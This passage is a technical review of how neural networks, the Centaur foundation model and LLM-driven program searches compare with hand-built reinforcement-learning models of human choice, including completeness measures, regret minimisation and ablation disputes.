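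The models may also have different information about who is choosing. A network can adapt to individuals, especially if it receives a label for each participant, but a rule with shared parameters can't. Fitting the rule to each person separately lets it adapt too, but each fit then uses only one person's data, while the network learns from the whole group. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) therefore uses two reference models for its simulated choosers. One is a delta rule with a single learning rate and β for the whole group, which matches how the researchers trained the networks. The other has the same form as the rule that produced the choices, with parameters estimated from each test participant's early trials. A network that beats the group-level rule but not the individually calibrated one may simply have adapted to each chooser, as in Katahira's simulations.

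The amount of training data matters too. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) note in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* that testing on held-out data tends to favour more flexible models as datasets grow. A laboratory with 40 participants should not expect to see the lead that a network has after training on hundreds of thousands of choices. More data will not put a network ahead of a rule that is already correct. In simulations by Ger and colleagues, the network always came second to the true rule, and the results were very similar with 100 and with 500 observations per simulated chooser.

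### The Horizon Task with 1,392 participants

In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report several comparisons between networks and a simple hand-built model, so readers can see how much the set-up matters. They combined data from 1,392 people who played 169,376 games of the Horizon Task, a total of 1,270,695 trials.

Each game has two slot machines with different average payoffs. On the first four trials, the participant has to play the machine that the screen indicates. She plays either each machine twice, or one machine once and the other three times. She then makes one free choice in the short-horizon condition or six in the long-horizon condition. Trying the less familiar machine is more useful when she can act on what she learns, so a long horizon should encourage exploration. Luo and colleagues mainly studied the first free choice, because participants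 in both conditions have the same information at that point. The main comparisons therefore use one choice per game, or about 122 per person, rather than all 1.27 million trials.

The hand-built model is a logistic choice model:

$$P(a) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(\Delta R + A\,\Delta I + B)/\eta\big)}$$

Δ*R* is the average payoff the participant has seen from machine *a* minus the average from the other machine. Δ*I* is 1 if *a* is the less familiar machine, −1 if it is the more familiar one, and 0 if she has played both twice. The fitted parameters are an information bonus *A*, a side bias *B* and the decision noise η. Suppose the less familiar machine has averaged 4 points more, the information bonus is 6 points and there is no side bias. The participant then chooses the less familiar machine with a probability of 73% if η = 10 and 62% if η = 20. The model has no learning rate and updates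 nothing from trial to trial, so comparing other models with it gives only indirect evidence about learning rules.

Both *A* and η were higher in the long-horizon condition. Researchers usually interpret the higher η as random exploration, but it could also reflect a pattern that the logistic model cannot express. If so, a flexible network should predict long-horizon choices much better than the logistic model.

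Luo and colleagues first compared the models with a pseudo-*R*², which is 1 minus the model's NLL divided by the NLL of a model that always gives the same probability. The networks did much better on this measure. The logistic model scored 0.217, and seven kinds of network scored between 0.312 (a network with two units) and 0.385. The comparison looks very different on accuracy, which here means the true hit rate on held-out games. The network accuracies are averages over the different kinds of network.

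| Comparison | Short horizon, logistic | Short horizon, networks | Long horizon, logistic | Long horizon, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody, no participant identity | 0.807 | 0.811 | 0.732 | 0.731 |
| Separate logistic fits; networks with participant identity | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.737 | 0.759 |
| First game only | 0.881 | 0.828 | 0.767 | 0.753 |

Without participant identity, the networks and the logistic model were almost equally accurate. The test set contained roughly 8,500 games per condition, so the networks' advantage in the short condition was about 34 choices. The logistic model was more accurate on first games, but that test set had only about 139 games in total, and the model's lead in the short condition was about four choices. This difference is too small to show that the logistic model is better.

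The fairest comparison is between logistic models fitted separately to each participant and networks that received participant identity, because both could adapt to individuals and both were tested on the same games. In this comparison, the networks led by about two percentage points. That lead may overstate their advantage, because each logistic model was fitted to about 49 training games on average, while the networks learned from all participants' training games. A logistic model that estimated individual and population parameters together might close some of the gap.

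The pseudo-*R*² values also come from networks that were given participant identity. Luo and colleagues describe both sides of that comparison as subject-level, but they don't state whether the logistic score of 0.217 comes from separate fits for each participant. If it doesn't, only the networks had information about individuals. If it does, overconfidence may explain why the gap in pseudo-*R*² looks so much larger than the gap in accuracy. If a participant happens to choose the better machine in all of her training games, her estimated η is close to zero. The model then assigns almost no probability to the other machine, so a single exception in the test games raises the NLL sharply but counts as just one miss for accuracy.

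No network predicted long-horizon choices as accurately as short-horizon ones. With participant identity, the accuracy gap was 6.0 percentage points for the networks and 6.1 for the logistic model. On first games, the gap was 7.5 points for the networks and 11.3 for the logistic model. The networks' gap was smaller because they were less accurate than the logistic model in both conditions, and by a wider margin on short-horizon choices. The table therefore doesn't support Luo and colleagues' suggestion that the networks found some structure in long-horizon choices.

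They also tested whether events in earlier games explained the difference. Networks that carried information from game to game scored 0.784 and 0.730, below the separate logistic fits. But these networks carried over only the instructed trials and the type of game, not the participant's free choices, so they had little chance to learn that person's habits.

Another network predicted all six free choices in the long condition. Its accuracy rose as the game went on but stayed below the short-horizon level even on the last choice. This lower accuracy is weaker evidence of randomness than it seems, because during testing the network received its own earlier predictions instead of the participant's actual choices.

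Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining difference "does not by itself establish irreducible stochasticity", since gaze, arousal or boredom could influence choices in ways the data don't record. This is more cautious than the paper's title. Still, the results support the classical interpretation of η, because a variety of flexible models with the same information could not predict much of what the logistic model treats as noise. The results are weaker evidence about tasks in which people learn over a long series of choices. A first free choice follows only four trials that the experimenter controls, so there is little history for a network to use. In the drifting four-picture bandit, where history matters much more, Eckstein and colleagues' network scored 68.3%, compared with 60.6% for their best classical model.

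### Completeness

A lead of two or eight points is hard to judge without knowing how much of the behaviour anyone could predict. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. Completeness is the share of the possible improvement over a naive prediction that a theory achieves:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of naive rule} - \text{error of theory}}{\text{error of naive rule} - \text{lowest possible error}}$$

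They applied it to 8,906 answers from 179 students, who stated the smallest certain payment they would accept in place of a gamble. Predicting that each answer would equal the gamble's average payoff gave a squared error of 103.81. Prospect theory, which allows for distorted probabilities, reduced this to 67.38. People disagreed so much that even the best prediction for each gamble had an error of 65.58. Prospect theory was therefore 95% complete, compared with 11% for expected utility theory.

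The following numbers for a four-option bandit are invented. Guessing has an NLL of 1.39, a plain delta rule 0.95 and a network 0.85. If the network's score is the best possible, the rule's completeness is (1.39 − 0.95)/(1.39 − 0.85), or 81%. Adding forgetting and perseveration to the rule lowers its NLL to 0.90 and raises its completeness to 91%. If a better network then reaches 0.80, the same rule's completeness falls to 83%.

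The main difficulty in using the measure for learning tasks arises at the last step. With 50 gambles and thousands of answers, Fudenberg and colleagues could average the answers to each gamble. In a bandit with two options and two outcomes, there are more than a million possible histories after ten trials, so almost nobody has the same history as anyone else. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes the usual substitute, which is a flexible model's score. This substitute overstates completeness if a better model exists.

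Measured this way, with guessing as the naive rule, Eckstein and colleagues' best classical model is about 88% complete. In Luo and colleagues' study, the logistic model is 56% complete when compared with the best network on pseudo-*R*². On accuracy, it is between 91% and 94% complete when both kinds of model could adapt to individuals, and about 99% or more when neither could. NLL and accuracy are different scales, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but they show how much completeness depends on the set-up. It also varies between tasks. Liang reports that a well-known hand-written learning rule for repeated games was only about 30% complete in one game, because it did not capture a pattern in how players alternated between moves.

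### Restrictiveness and transfer

A theory can also be complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. To detect this, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure restrictiveness, or how much a theory rules out. They generate random patterns of behaviour that satisfy a few basic requirements, such as preferring more money to less, and fit the theory to each one. They then divide the theory's lowest error on each pattern by the error of a naive rule, and average these ratios to get the restrictiveness. A score of 0 means the theory can fit every pattern perfectly, and a score of 1 means it never does better than the naive rule.

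Prospect theory with three parameters had a restrictiveness of only 0.29, so its 95% completeness is less impressive than it seems. Removing the parameter that bends the value of money lowered completeness only to 91% but raised restrictiveness to 0.49. A theory with few parameters is not necessarily restrictive, which is one reason why counting parameters is a poor way to compare a rule with a network. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) combines completeness and restrictiveness in a single score. The score covers all the predictions a theory's parameters allow, not just the best-fitting one, so a theory that permits many poor predictions scores lower.

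These studies measured economic theories, but the same procedure would work for learning rules. A delta rule with a positive β cannot represent someone who becomes less likely to repeat a choice the more it pays, whereas a large network can represent that pattern and nearly any other. So when a plain delta rule predicts almost as well as a network, that is evidence that people move towards options that pay more. Each term added to the rule weakens this evidence a little, because the model can then fit more patterns unrelated to reward.

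Restrictive theories may also transfer better to new situations. Liang describes work on choices between gambles in which flexible algorithms predicted better than economic models within a single dataset, but worse when trained on one dataset and tested on another. The economic models had the advantage specifically when the gambles changed. Fitted learning rules may not transfer, however. With its old parameters, the classical model barely beat guessing on Binz and colleagues' three-option Horizon Task.

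## The case for using networks to find better equations

A researcher who writes learning rules by hand can only include mechanisms she has thought of. A network can learn others, but it doesn't produce an equation for them. Some researchers therefore use networks and foundation models to improve a theory. The flexible model's score shows how much predictable behaviour the theory misses, and its individual predictions help locate the failures, but the final product is still a short equation. Ji-An and colleagues did this when they took the drift rule from a tiny network and added it to a classical model.

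### Scientific regret minimisation

Many of the choices that a rule predicts worst are noise, so they don't show how to improve it. If a rule gives left a probability of 0.9 and the participant picks right, the rule may still be correct, since it predicts that she will pick right on one such trial in ten. Scientific regret minimisation, which Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths proposed in 2020, uses a flexible model to filter out these trials. If a network also gave right a probability of 0.1, the choice was probably noise. If the network gave right 0.8, the choice was predictable in a way the rule didn't capture. The rule's regret on that trial is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, ln 0.8 − ln 0.1, or about 2.1. The researcher collects the trials with the most regret, looks for a pattern they share, changes the rule to capture it and refits. These steps can be repeated until the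 rule predicts as well as the network.

The method usually requires a large dataset from the task being studied to train the network. Binz and colleagues instead used Centaur, in a case study with fewer than a hundred participants. Participants chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had each rated good or bad. The original study had considered three strategies: counting the good ratings, weighting each rating by the expert's reliability (0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6), and following the most reliable expert who rated the two products differently, a heuristic called take-the-best.

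Binz and colleagues first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in text, to explain the participants' choices. One of its explanations combined two of the strategies: people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. As an equation, this fitted better than any of the original three. Its Akaike information criterion (AIC), on which lower is better, was 181.7, but Centaur's was 72.5. The researchers then inspected the ten choices with the most regret. The choices that Centaur predicted well and the equation did not had something in common: the participant had picked the product with fewer good ratings, but a more reliable expert had liked it. Reliability therefore mattered even without a tie, so the researchers replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average:

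$$P(A) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\,\big[\lambda\,T(A) + (1-\lambda)\,E(A)\big]\Big)$$

Here *E* is the number of good ratings, and *T* is their weighted sum, with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 from the most to the least reliable of the four experts. Each expert therefore outweighs all the less reliable ones together. The fitted parameter λ sets the balance between *E* and *T*. Suppose only the most reliable expert likes product A and only the two least reliable like product B. With β = 2, the tie-breaking rule gives A a 12% probability of being chosen, because B has more good ratings. With the same β and λ = 0.8, the new rule gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.7, so the probability of choosing A is 65%.

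The new equation's AIC was 71.7, about the same as Centaur's. One extra parameter would not lower the AIC by 110 points by chance, so the amendment captures a real pattern in the choices. The tie with Centaur is less certain, because the researchers fitted the equation to each test participant's own choices, while Centaur had never trained on those participants. The same participants also supplied the ten choices that suggested the amendment. Centaur had trained on other people from this experiment, so the case study doesn't show how well the method works on a task that is new to Centaur.

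The equation also doesn't establish how people make these choices. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine heuristics and do not use a weighted sum, but both heuristics in the equation are weighted sums, so their average is one too. With λ = 0.8, that average gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Someone who mixes the two heuristics would make exactly the same choices as someone who simply trusts the top expert far more than the others. The case study shows that people's weights fall off more steeply than the original study assumed, but not which of these two processes produces them.

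Later work automates more of the procedure. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) use Centaur to find the gaps and a reasoning language model to write the revisions. They report readable models that predict at the noise ceiling on a multi-attribute task. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to two-step tasks. A language-model agent proposes mechanisms for cases where a language model fits people's choices better than a classical dual-systems model does. In one version, the agent also receives summaries of which parts of that language model were active.

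### Charging a network for what it remembers

Regret minimisation uses only a network's predictions, not how it makes them. In *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023) instead trained networks to have internal variables few and separate enough to interpret.

In a disentangled network, each internal variable *z* passes through a noisy channel on its way to the next trial:

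$$\tilde z \sim \mathcal{N}(m\,z,\; s^2)$$

Training sets the multiplier *m* and the amount of noise *s*. Each channel's penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its output and pure noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When *m* = 0 and *s* = 1, the output is pure noise, so the channel carries no information and its penalty is zero. With *m* = 1, the penalty for passing on a value of 1 is about 0.8 if *s* is 0.5 and about 2.3 if *s* is 0.1. The network's training loss is its prediction error plus the sum of the channel penalties multiplied by a weight that the researcher chooses. A channel therefore stays open only if its information improves the predictions enough to offset its weighted penalty.

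Each variable also has its own small update network, which moves the variable part of the way towards a target, as the delta rule does. Each input to an update network passes through a separate channel with its own penalty. After training, a researcher can see which variables the network still uses and what each one depends on.

Miller and colleagues tested the method on two simulated agents, each making half a million choices between two options. A Q-learning agent kept a value for each option. The network could have used five variables but kept two. These closely followed the agent's two values, and each changed only when the agent chose the corresponding option. The other agent, an actor–critic, has no option values. It keeps a running average of reward across all its choices and a preference for one option over the other, which it changes when a reward is above or below that average.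 The network again kept two variables. One received only the reward, and the other received the choice, the reward and the first variable, as in the agent's design. This is a strong result for anyone who wants to recover option values, because both agents learn from reward but only the Q-learning agent assigns values to the options.

The researchers then fitted networks to the choices of 20 rats in a drifting two-armed bandit task. They compared them with the best hand-built model of the same data, the product of an intensive modelling effort. That model has a fast reward-seeking component, a slower perseverative one and a very slow "gambler's fallacy" component. The disentangled networks predicted about as well as this model with a penalty weight of 0.003. When the weight was 0.001, they did slightly better and matched a standard recurrent network.

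The number of variables, and so the number of processes a researcher would infer, depended on the penalty she chose. For one example rat, a weight of 0.03 left a single variable that mixed reward-seeking with perseveration. At 0.01, a second, slower variable appeared that tracked only perseveration. At 0.003, there was a third, very slow variable that changed how the other two were updated, whereas the hand-built model's slow component only influences choice. Miller and colleagues describe their networks as both interpretable and more accurate than the best hand-built model, but the three networks they plot all used larger penalties than the more accurate ones. They also caution that a recovered model is only a hypothesis and may not match the brain's true mechanism.

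Other researchers have since tried to derive equations from networks. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* introduces SPICE, which fits recurrent networks to behaviour and then searches for equations with few terms that describe what the networks learned. *Data driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* also searches for equations in human data and finds nonlinear learning, whereas the flexible update rule in Eckstein and colleagues' four-picture task was almost linear. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) points out that such methods can find only equations that their limited vocabulary can express.

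### Searching through programs

A language model can write a much wider range of candidate theories. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted FunSearch, a tool that combines a language model with an evolutionary algorithm, to write programs that model choice. Each program's score is how well it predicts the choices of people, rats or flies in a reward-learning task. The language model receives high-scoring programs and writes variations on them, and the best of these go into later prompts. For all three species, the evolved programs predicted choices better than the best existing hand-built models.

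GeCCo, which Rmus and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies more on the prompt. The language model receives a description of the task, writes complete models as Python functions and revises them after feedback on how well they predicted.

*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) calls models discovered this way "inherently interpretable" because they are code. Anyone who can program can follow each step, but a long program can be hard to understand as a theory. *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models of human and animal behavior?* (2025), an online summary of Castro and colleagues' work, describes a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability and says the team chose its final programs mostly for accuracy.

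Other researchers give simplicity more weight. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) evolved programs for a repeated strategic game, but analysed the simplest programs that fitted well rather than the most accurate ones. It treats these programs as hypotheses, not established mechanisms. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* presents DataDIVER, which selects programs for both fit and simplicity. The paper reports that some of the programs' new predictions held up when the researchers reanalysed existing data. This is better evidence for a discovered theory than a good fit, because the search did not select the programs for those predictions.

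A search that selects only for fit can also produce programs that use the choice they are supposed to predict. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) gives an example from the two-stage task, in which a program adds a bonus to the value of the action the participant took on the current trial, then computes the probability of that action. The paper's own search method, DisCo, includes a Validator that rejects programs that use the current choice or future outcomes, or that give different predictions for the same input. A second component, the Cleaner, prompts the language model to remove or merge parameters whose estimates are very highly correlated or hardly differ between people.

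These checks matter a great deal. Kwon and colleagues scored models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes each parameter; lower scores are better. On the two-stage task, searches with both safeguards averaged about 221, compared with 258 for the hand-built rule they started from. One search with neither safeguard reached 37, a score that would require predicting almost every choice with near-certainty. They also ran GeCCo five times on each of three tasks, and on each task two of the five final models broke the rules or contained errors in calculating their own fit. GeCCo's valid models were about as good as DisCo's on the two-stage and learning tasks when the researchers fitted and scored the models on the same trials, as GeCCo does during its search. DisCo's clearest advantage is therefore that its models are valid.

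### One program and its rivals

In Kwon and colleagues' learning task, 386 people each made 90 choices among three options. At any time, one option paid off 80% of the time and the other two 20%, and the best option changed every 15 trials. The standard hand-built model for this task is a delta rule with separate learning rates for outcomes above and below expectation. When DisCo's search started from this rule, the best program it found works as follows:

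1. All three options start with a value of 0.
2. Before each choice, softmax with inverse temperature β turns the values into choice probabilities.
3. After the choice, the delta rule updates the chosen option's value, with the same learning rate α for good and bad outcomes.
4. The program multiplies the values of the two unchosen options by 1 − γ.

This program is the delta rule with forgetting, which modellers had been using long before this search. But Kwon and colleagues derive a prediction from it that they consider new, namely that people should take longer to switch to a new best option if they have not chosen it for a long time. They report no test of it.

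The researchers also started the search from a null model, which gives every option the same probability. The best program from that search was a plain delta rule with one learning rate and no forgetting.

| Model | Parameters | BIC | Approximate NLL per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built rule with two learning rates | 3 | 76.06 | 0.72 |
| Best program from the null model | 2 | 70.57 | 0.70 |
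| Best program from the hand-built rule | 3 | 70.27 | 0.65 |

The two discovered programs have nearly the same BIC. The last column removes the penalty for parameters, assuming the researchers calculated it from the 45 trials per person that they scored. By this estimate, the program with forgetting predicted noticeably better, but the penalty for its extra parameter offset nearly all of that advantage. This penalty is arguably too strict, because the researchers estimated the parameters on each person's first 45 trials and scored the models on the last 45.

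Chance also affected the result. Only one of the five searches from the hand-built rule scored close to 70, and the other four scored above 74. All five searches from the null model scored between 70.57 and 70.94. GeCCo, which also started from the hand-built rule, arrived at a single learning rate too, but in its model the values of all options decayed, including the chosen one. The same data therefore led to at least three accounts, depending on the method and the starting model. *Toward an automated science of the mind* warns that searches can produce different programs that make the same predictions, and that language models introduce biases from their training data.

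Two equations can predict the same choices from different values, which matters for anyone who wants to read values off a discovered equation. Suppose all three options have a value of 0.6, and a participant chooses the left one and gets nothing. In the rule with two learning rates, if the rate for bad outcomes is 0.1, the value of left falls to 0.54 and the others stay at 0.6. In the rule with forgetting, if α is 0.3 and γ is 0.2, the value of left falls to 0.42 and the others decay to 0.48. In both cases, left ends up 0.06 below the others. Softmax probabilities depend only on such differences, so with β = 4 both rules give a 28% chance that the participant chooses left again.

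But the interpretations are very different. Under the rule with two rates, she hardly reacts to a failure, which a clinician might take as a sign that bad outcomes matter little to her. Under the rule with forgetting, she reacts three times as strongly, but her memory of the alternatives also fades. The estimated value of the options she didn't choose is 0.6 under the first rule and 0.48 under the second.

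More trials can distinguish the two accounts. If she ignores an option for ten trials, its value stays at 0.6 under the first rule and falls to about 0.06 under the second. A researcher should therefore run the search from several starting models and, if the results differ, design an experiment in which the equations make different predictions. If the searches agree, that would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the same language model wrote all the candidates.

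### Whether a readable equation contains a term for worth

A readable equation can help recover the option values behind a person's choices. In the two-stage task, the best program that started from a mixture of model-based and model-free learning kept that mixture and added a separate bias against repeating an action that had just gone unrewarded. This bias keeps switches after unrewarded actions from distorting the learned values.

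The labels in a discovered program are less reliable, because the language model writes them along with the code. In the two-stage program, a comment describes the new term as a bias towards avoiding "previously punished actions", although the task had no punishments, only missing rewards. The term can also be negative, which would make people more likely to repeat an unrewarded action. The forgetting program still has "risk-sensitive" in its heading, which referred to two learning rates that the program no longer has. Researchers also have to check what the equation does with a variable called "value".

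Even with accurate labels, these equations have no term for how much the participant wants the reward. All the programs for the learning task code a reward as 1 for everybody. If a language model proposed a program that multiplied the outcome by a personal worth, *w*, β could offset any change in *w*. The new parameter would add about 3.8 points to the BIC without improving the fit, so the search would discard the program. Even if the program survived, the Cleaner, which is designed to remove this kind of redundancy, might merge *w* with β. In an experiment with only one kind of reward, a good search for short equations will therefore tend to remove a term for worth.

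The removal is correct if the aim is to describe choices in as few terms as possible, because the data contain no information about *w*. Better search methods or language models would not change that, but a different experiment could. If some choices led to money and others to snacks, the ratio of their worths could affect which option a participant chose, so a search could keep a term for it.

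## Whether accurate models respond to reward as the chooser does

A low NLL on held-out choices does not guarantee that a model responds to a changed reward as the participant would. An experimenter can learn how much a reward affects a participant's choices by changing the reward and seeing what she chooses next. In an ablation, the researcher instead runs the experiment on a model that already predicts her choices well, removing or replacing the rewards in its input and measuring how much its predictions change. A small change is evidence that the participant hardly relied on rewards only if the model responds to changed rewards as she would.

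### How past choices stand in for past rewards

People's choices carry information about the rewards they received earlier. Someone who has picked the left option twelve times in a row has probably been well rewarded for it, so a model that receives only her choices can still predict with some confidence that she will pick it again.

Suppose that a participant repeats her choice 95% of the time after a good payoff and 30% of the time after a bad one, and that 90% of payoffs during her long runs are good. A model that receives the payoffs can predict repetition with probability 0.95 or 0.3, depending on the last payoff, and achieves an average NLL of 0.24. A model without the payoffs can only predict her average rate of repetition, which is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 88.5%. Its NLL is 0.36, compared with 0.69 for guessing. It therefore achieves about three quarters of the other model's improvement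 over guessing, even though a single bad payoff lowers her probability of repeating by 65 percentage points.

If the payoffs changed so that half were bad, the chooser would repeat only 62.5% of her choices, but the model without payoffs would still predict that she repeats 88.5%. A network that receives payoffs can predict any rate between these two. It is trained only to predict the next choice, so when past choices already provide most of the information, learning exactly how payoffs matter improves its predictions little.

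### The dispute over Centaur

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argued that much of Centaur's advantage comes from dependencies between successive choices. They tested this by editing the transcripts that Centaur receives. In a bandit task where neighbouring options pay similar amounts, they deleted the purpose of the task, the description of the rewards and every payoff, leaving little more than the available keys and the participant's choices. In a judgement task where people rate items from several cues, they deleted the cues, leaving only a string of numbers. Centaur still outperformed the task-specific models with these edited transcripts. In other tasks, they left the task intact but removed the participant's earlier choices, and Centaur underperformed.

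Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, thought Centaur might have inferred the missing instructions from the remaining text. They tested it on the four tasks where it had predicted people best, using three kinds of altered transcript: one with no instructions, one with only the participant's choices, and one with the instructions replaced by an order to always output the letter J. Centaur did not follow this order. It predicted people's choices better than the task-specific models on all four tasks with either the misleading instructions or no instructions, and on two of the four with only the choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions. They also found that it predicted significantly better with the original transcript than with any altered one, so it was using some of what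 they had removed.

The instruction to output J is a poor test of understanding. Centaur was trained to predict what participants do, and the rest of each transcript shows a participant who doesn't always press J, so it is reasonable to predict that she will continue as before. An instruction that participants could plausibly follow would be more informative. For example, researchers could tell people to collect as *few* points as possible and check whether Centaur predicts that they will stop choosing the option that gives the most points.

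The transcripts with only choices matter most for the question of reward, because the other two versions kept all the payoffs. But the results with choices alone show only that choices are enough for fairly good predictions, not that Centaur disregards payoffs when it receives them or that the participants did.

### Removing one kind of information at a time

Oh and Gobet replied in August 2026 with a more systematic test on their own smaller models. Each critique had covered four experiments, and neither had separated the content of a transcript from its layout. Oh and Gobet removed information in three steps. First, they deleted the instructions. Second, they restored one line naming the possible responses and replaced every stimulus and outcome with a vague phrase, keeping the rest of each sentence. A line such as "You press C and get -8 points", from the transcripts of Binz and colleagues,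 would become "You press C and get some points". Third, they removed the sentences about stimuli and outcomes, leaving only the choices and the line naming the responses.

They measured the effect of each step as retention, the share of the model's lead over guessing that survives:

$$R = \frac{\text{NLL of guessing} - \text{NLL after removal}}{\text{NLL of guessing} - \text{NLL with the full transcript}}$$

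Retention is 1 if the model loses no performance and 0 if it does no better than guessing. Average retention across eight models fell to 0.84 without instructions, −0.12 with the content masked and −0.26 with only the choices. Oh and Gobet conclude from these numbers that choice history alone cannot account for the models' performance.

Oh and Gobet state in their abstract that masking the content "destroys 75.7% of learned information". They ran the ablations on 32 experiments, but this figure is based on 27, because the other five mix several kinds of response or use a continuous scale and so have no single score for guessing. Retention fell by 1.26 over the three steps, and the figure is the share of that fall that came when they masked the content. A model that had lost 75.7% of its information would still predict better than guessing, whereas these models predicted worse than guessing.

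With masking, the models did worse than guessing, which shows that masking disrupts a model as well as removing information. A model that had only lost information should become less certain, and its score should approach the score for guessing. To score worse, it has to assign high probabilities to options that people did not choose. The training data for Oh and Gobet's models rarely, if ever, included a payoff of "some points", and on four experiments the models predicted better with less text in the transcript. Oh and Gobet suggest that the models may have treated the vague phrases as real values.

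The results also differ greatly between tasks, which the average does not show. Oh and Gobet ran the same ablations on Centaur itself. The table lists Centaur's NLL on eight of the tasks, including the four that Liu and Ding used, alongside the published scores of the classical models, which received all the information.

| Task | Full transcript | No instructions | Content masked | Choices only | Classical model | Guessing |
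|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting four-armed bandit | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.39 |
| Two-armed bandit | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Spatially correlated bandit | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.62 | 2.76 | 3.40 |
| Multi-task reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Gardening task | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Multiple-cue judgement | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
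| Two-stage task (2016 data) | 0.48 | 0.53 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Probabilistic instrumental learning | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2.07 | 2.01 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

On the drifting four-armed bandit, Centaur retains 78% of its lead over guessing when it receives only the choices ((1.39 − 0.86)/(1.39 − 0.71)). Even then, it predicts slightly better than a delta rule that receives every payoff. With payoffs masked, Centaur retains between about half and seven eighths of its lead on ten of the twelve bandit tasks that have a score for guessing, and does much worse than guessing on the other two.

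Those exceptions have a large effect on the average. In probabilistic instrumental learning, Centaur's initial lead over guessing is only about 0.19, so the jump to 2.07 gives a retention of about −7. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that dividing by so small a lead inflates the differences on this task. Calculated from their table, Centaur's mean retention over the 27 tasks is about −0.2 with the content masked, but the median is just under 0.5. Leaving out probabilistic instrumental learning raises the mean above zero. The order of the steps is more reliable than their size, because Centaur's predictions got worse at every step on 18 of the 27 tasks and Oh and Gobet's significance tests used ranks.

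The table also weakens the critics' case. They judged Centaur on the altered transcripts largely by whether it still outperformed the classical models, which is sometimes a very low standard. On the gardening task, where people learn which trees grow well in two gardens, the classical model scored 0.91, worse than the 0.69 that guessing would have scored. Given only the choices, Centaur outperforms the classical model on this task while predicting no better than guessing. On the two tasks where Xie and Zhu removed the payoffs or cues, Centaur retained about half of its lead in the bandit and a quarter in the judgement task.

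In their second test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the trials before each prediction 50 times and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied. Shuffling made almost no difference to the fine-tuned models' predictions in a task where 768 people picked the odd one out of three objects, and where order carries no information. It did change their predictions in a task where 1,295 people chose between earlier and later payments, and where each offer depended on the previous answer. This counts against the idea that the models treat every transcript as a sequence of habits. But neither task involves learning from payoffs, and a model that relied entirely on the last few answers would also be sensitive to order in the payment task.

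The evidence partly supports both sides. Centaur and smaller related models use much of what participants saw and earned, especially where the stimulus largely determines the answer, but in bandit tasks they can predict a large part of behaviour without knowing the payoffs. Neither finding shows how strongly the participants themselves responded to payoffs, because nobody knows what rule they followed.

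### Choosers whose rule is known

Hanbo Xie, who wrote the critique of Centaur with Zhu, avoided this problem by simulating the participants. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (September 2026), he trained models on simulated participants that followed a known rule. He then changed the rewards in the input and compared the change in each model's predictions with the change in the rule's probabilities.

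The main task is a four-armed bandit with 200 trials and drifting payoffs between 0 and 100. Each chooser updates the value of the chosen option by the delta rule, with its own learning rate, and then scores every option:

$$u(a) = w\,\frac{Q(a) - \bar{Q}}{c} + (1 - w)\,s\,K(a)$$

Here $\bar{Q}$ is the average of the four values, and *c* is a constant that puts values and habit on a similar scale. *K* is 1 for the last choice and 0 for the others. Half of the choosers have *s* = 1, which favours repeating the last choice, and half have *s* = −1, which discourages it. When one option has the highest score, the chooser picks it with probability 92.5% and each of the others with probability 2.5%. The reward weight *w* sets how much the payoffs matter, from 0, where only habit counts, to 1, where only learned values count.

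For each of seven reward weights, Xie trained separate models on 1,000 simulated choosers, with 250 more for validation and 250 for testing. He compared three kinds of neural network. The first was a gated recurrent network with two layers of 256 units, far larger than the tiny networks of Ji-An and colleagues. The second was a Transformer, the architecture behind language models, trained from scratch. The third was the Llama model underlying Centaur, fine-tuned similarly to Centaur but only on this task. He scored all of them on the last 50 trials.

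He compared them with the two classical reference models: a simple RL model fitted to the whole group, and a rule of the correct form fitted to each test chooser's first 150 trials.

Xie first trained some of the networks without rewards, so they could adapt to the missing information, unlike a model that first encounters "some points" during testing. At full reward weight, where payoffs alone determine the scores, Llama's NLL was 0.392 with rewards and 0.475 without them. Guessing gives an NLL of 1.386, so Llama without rewards kept about 92% of its lead over guessing. A researcher who took this as a measure of reward dependence would wrongly conclude that payoffs hardly mattered.

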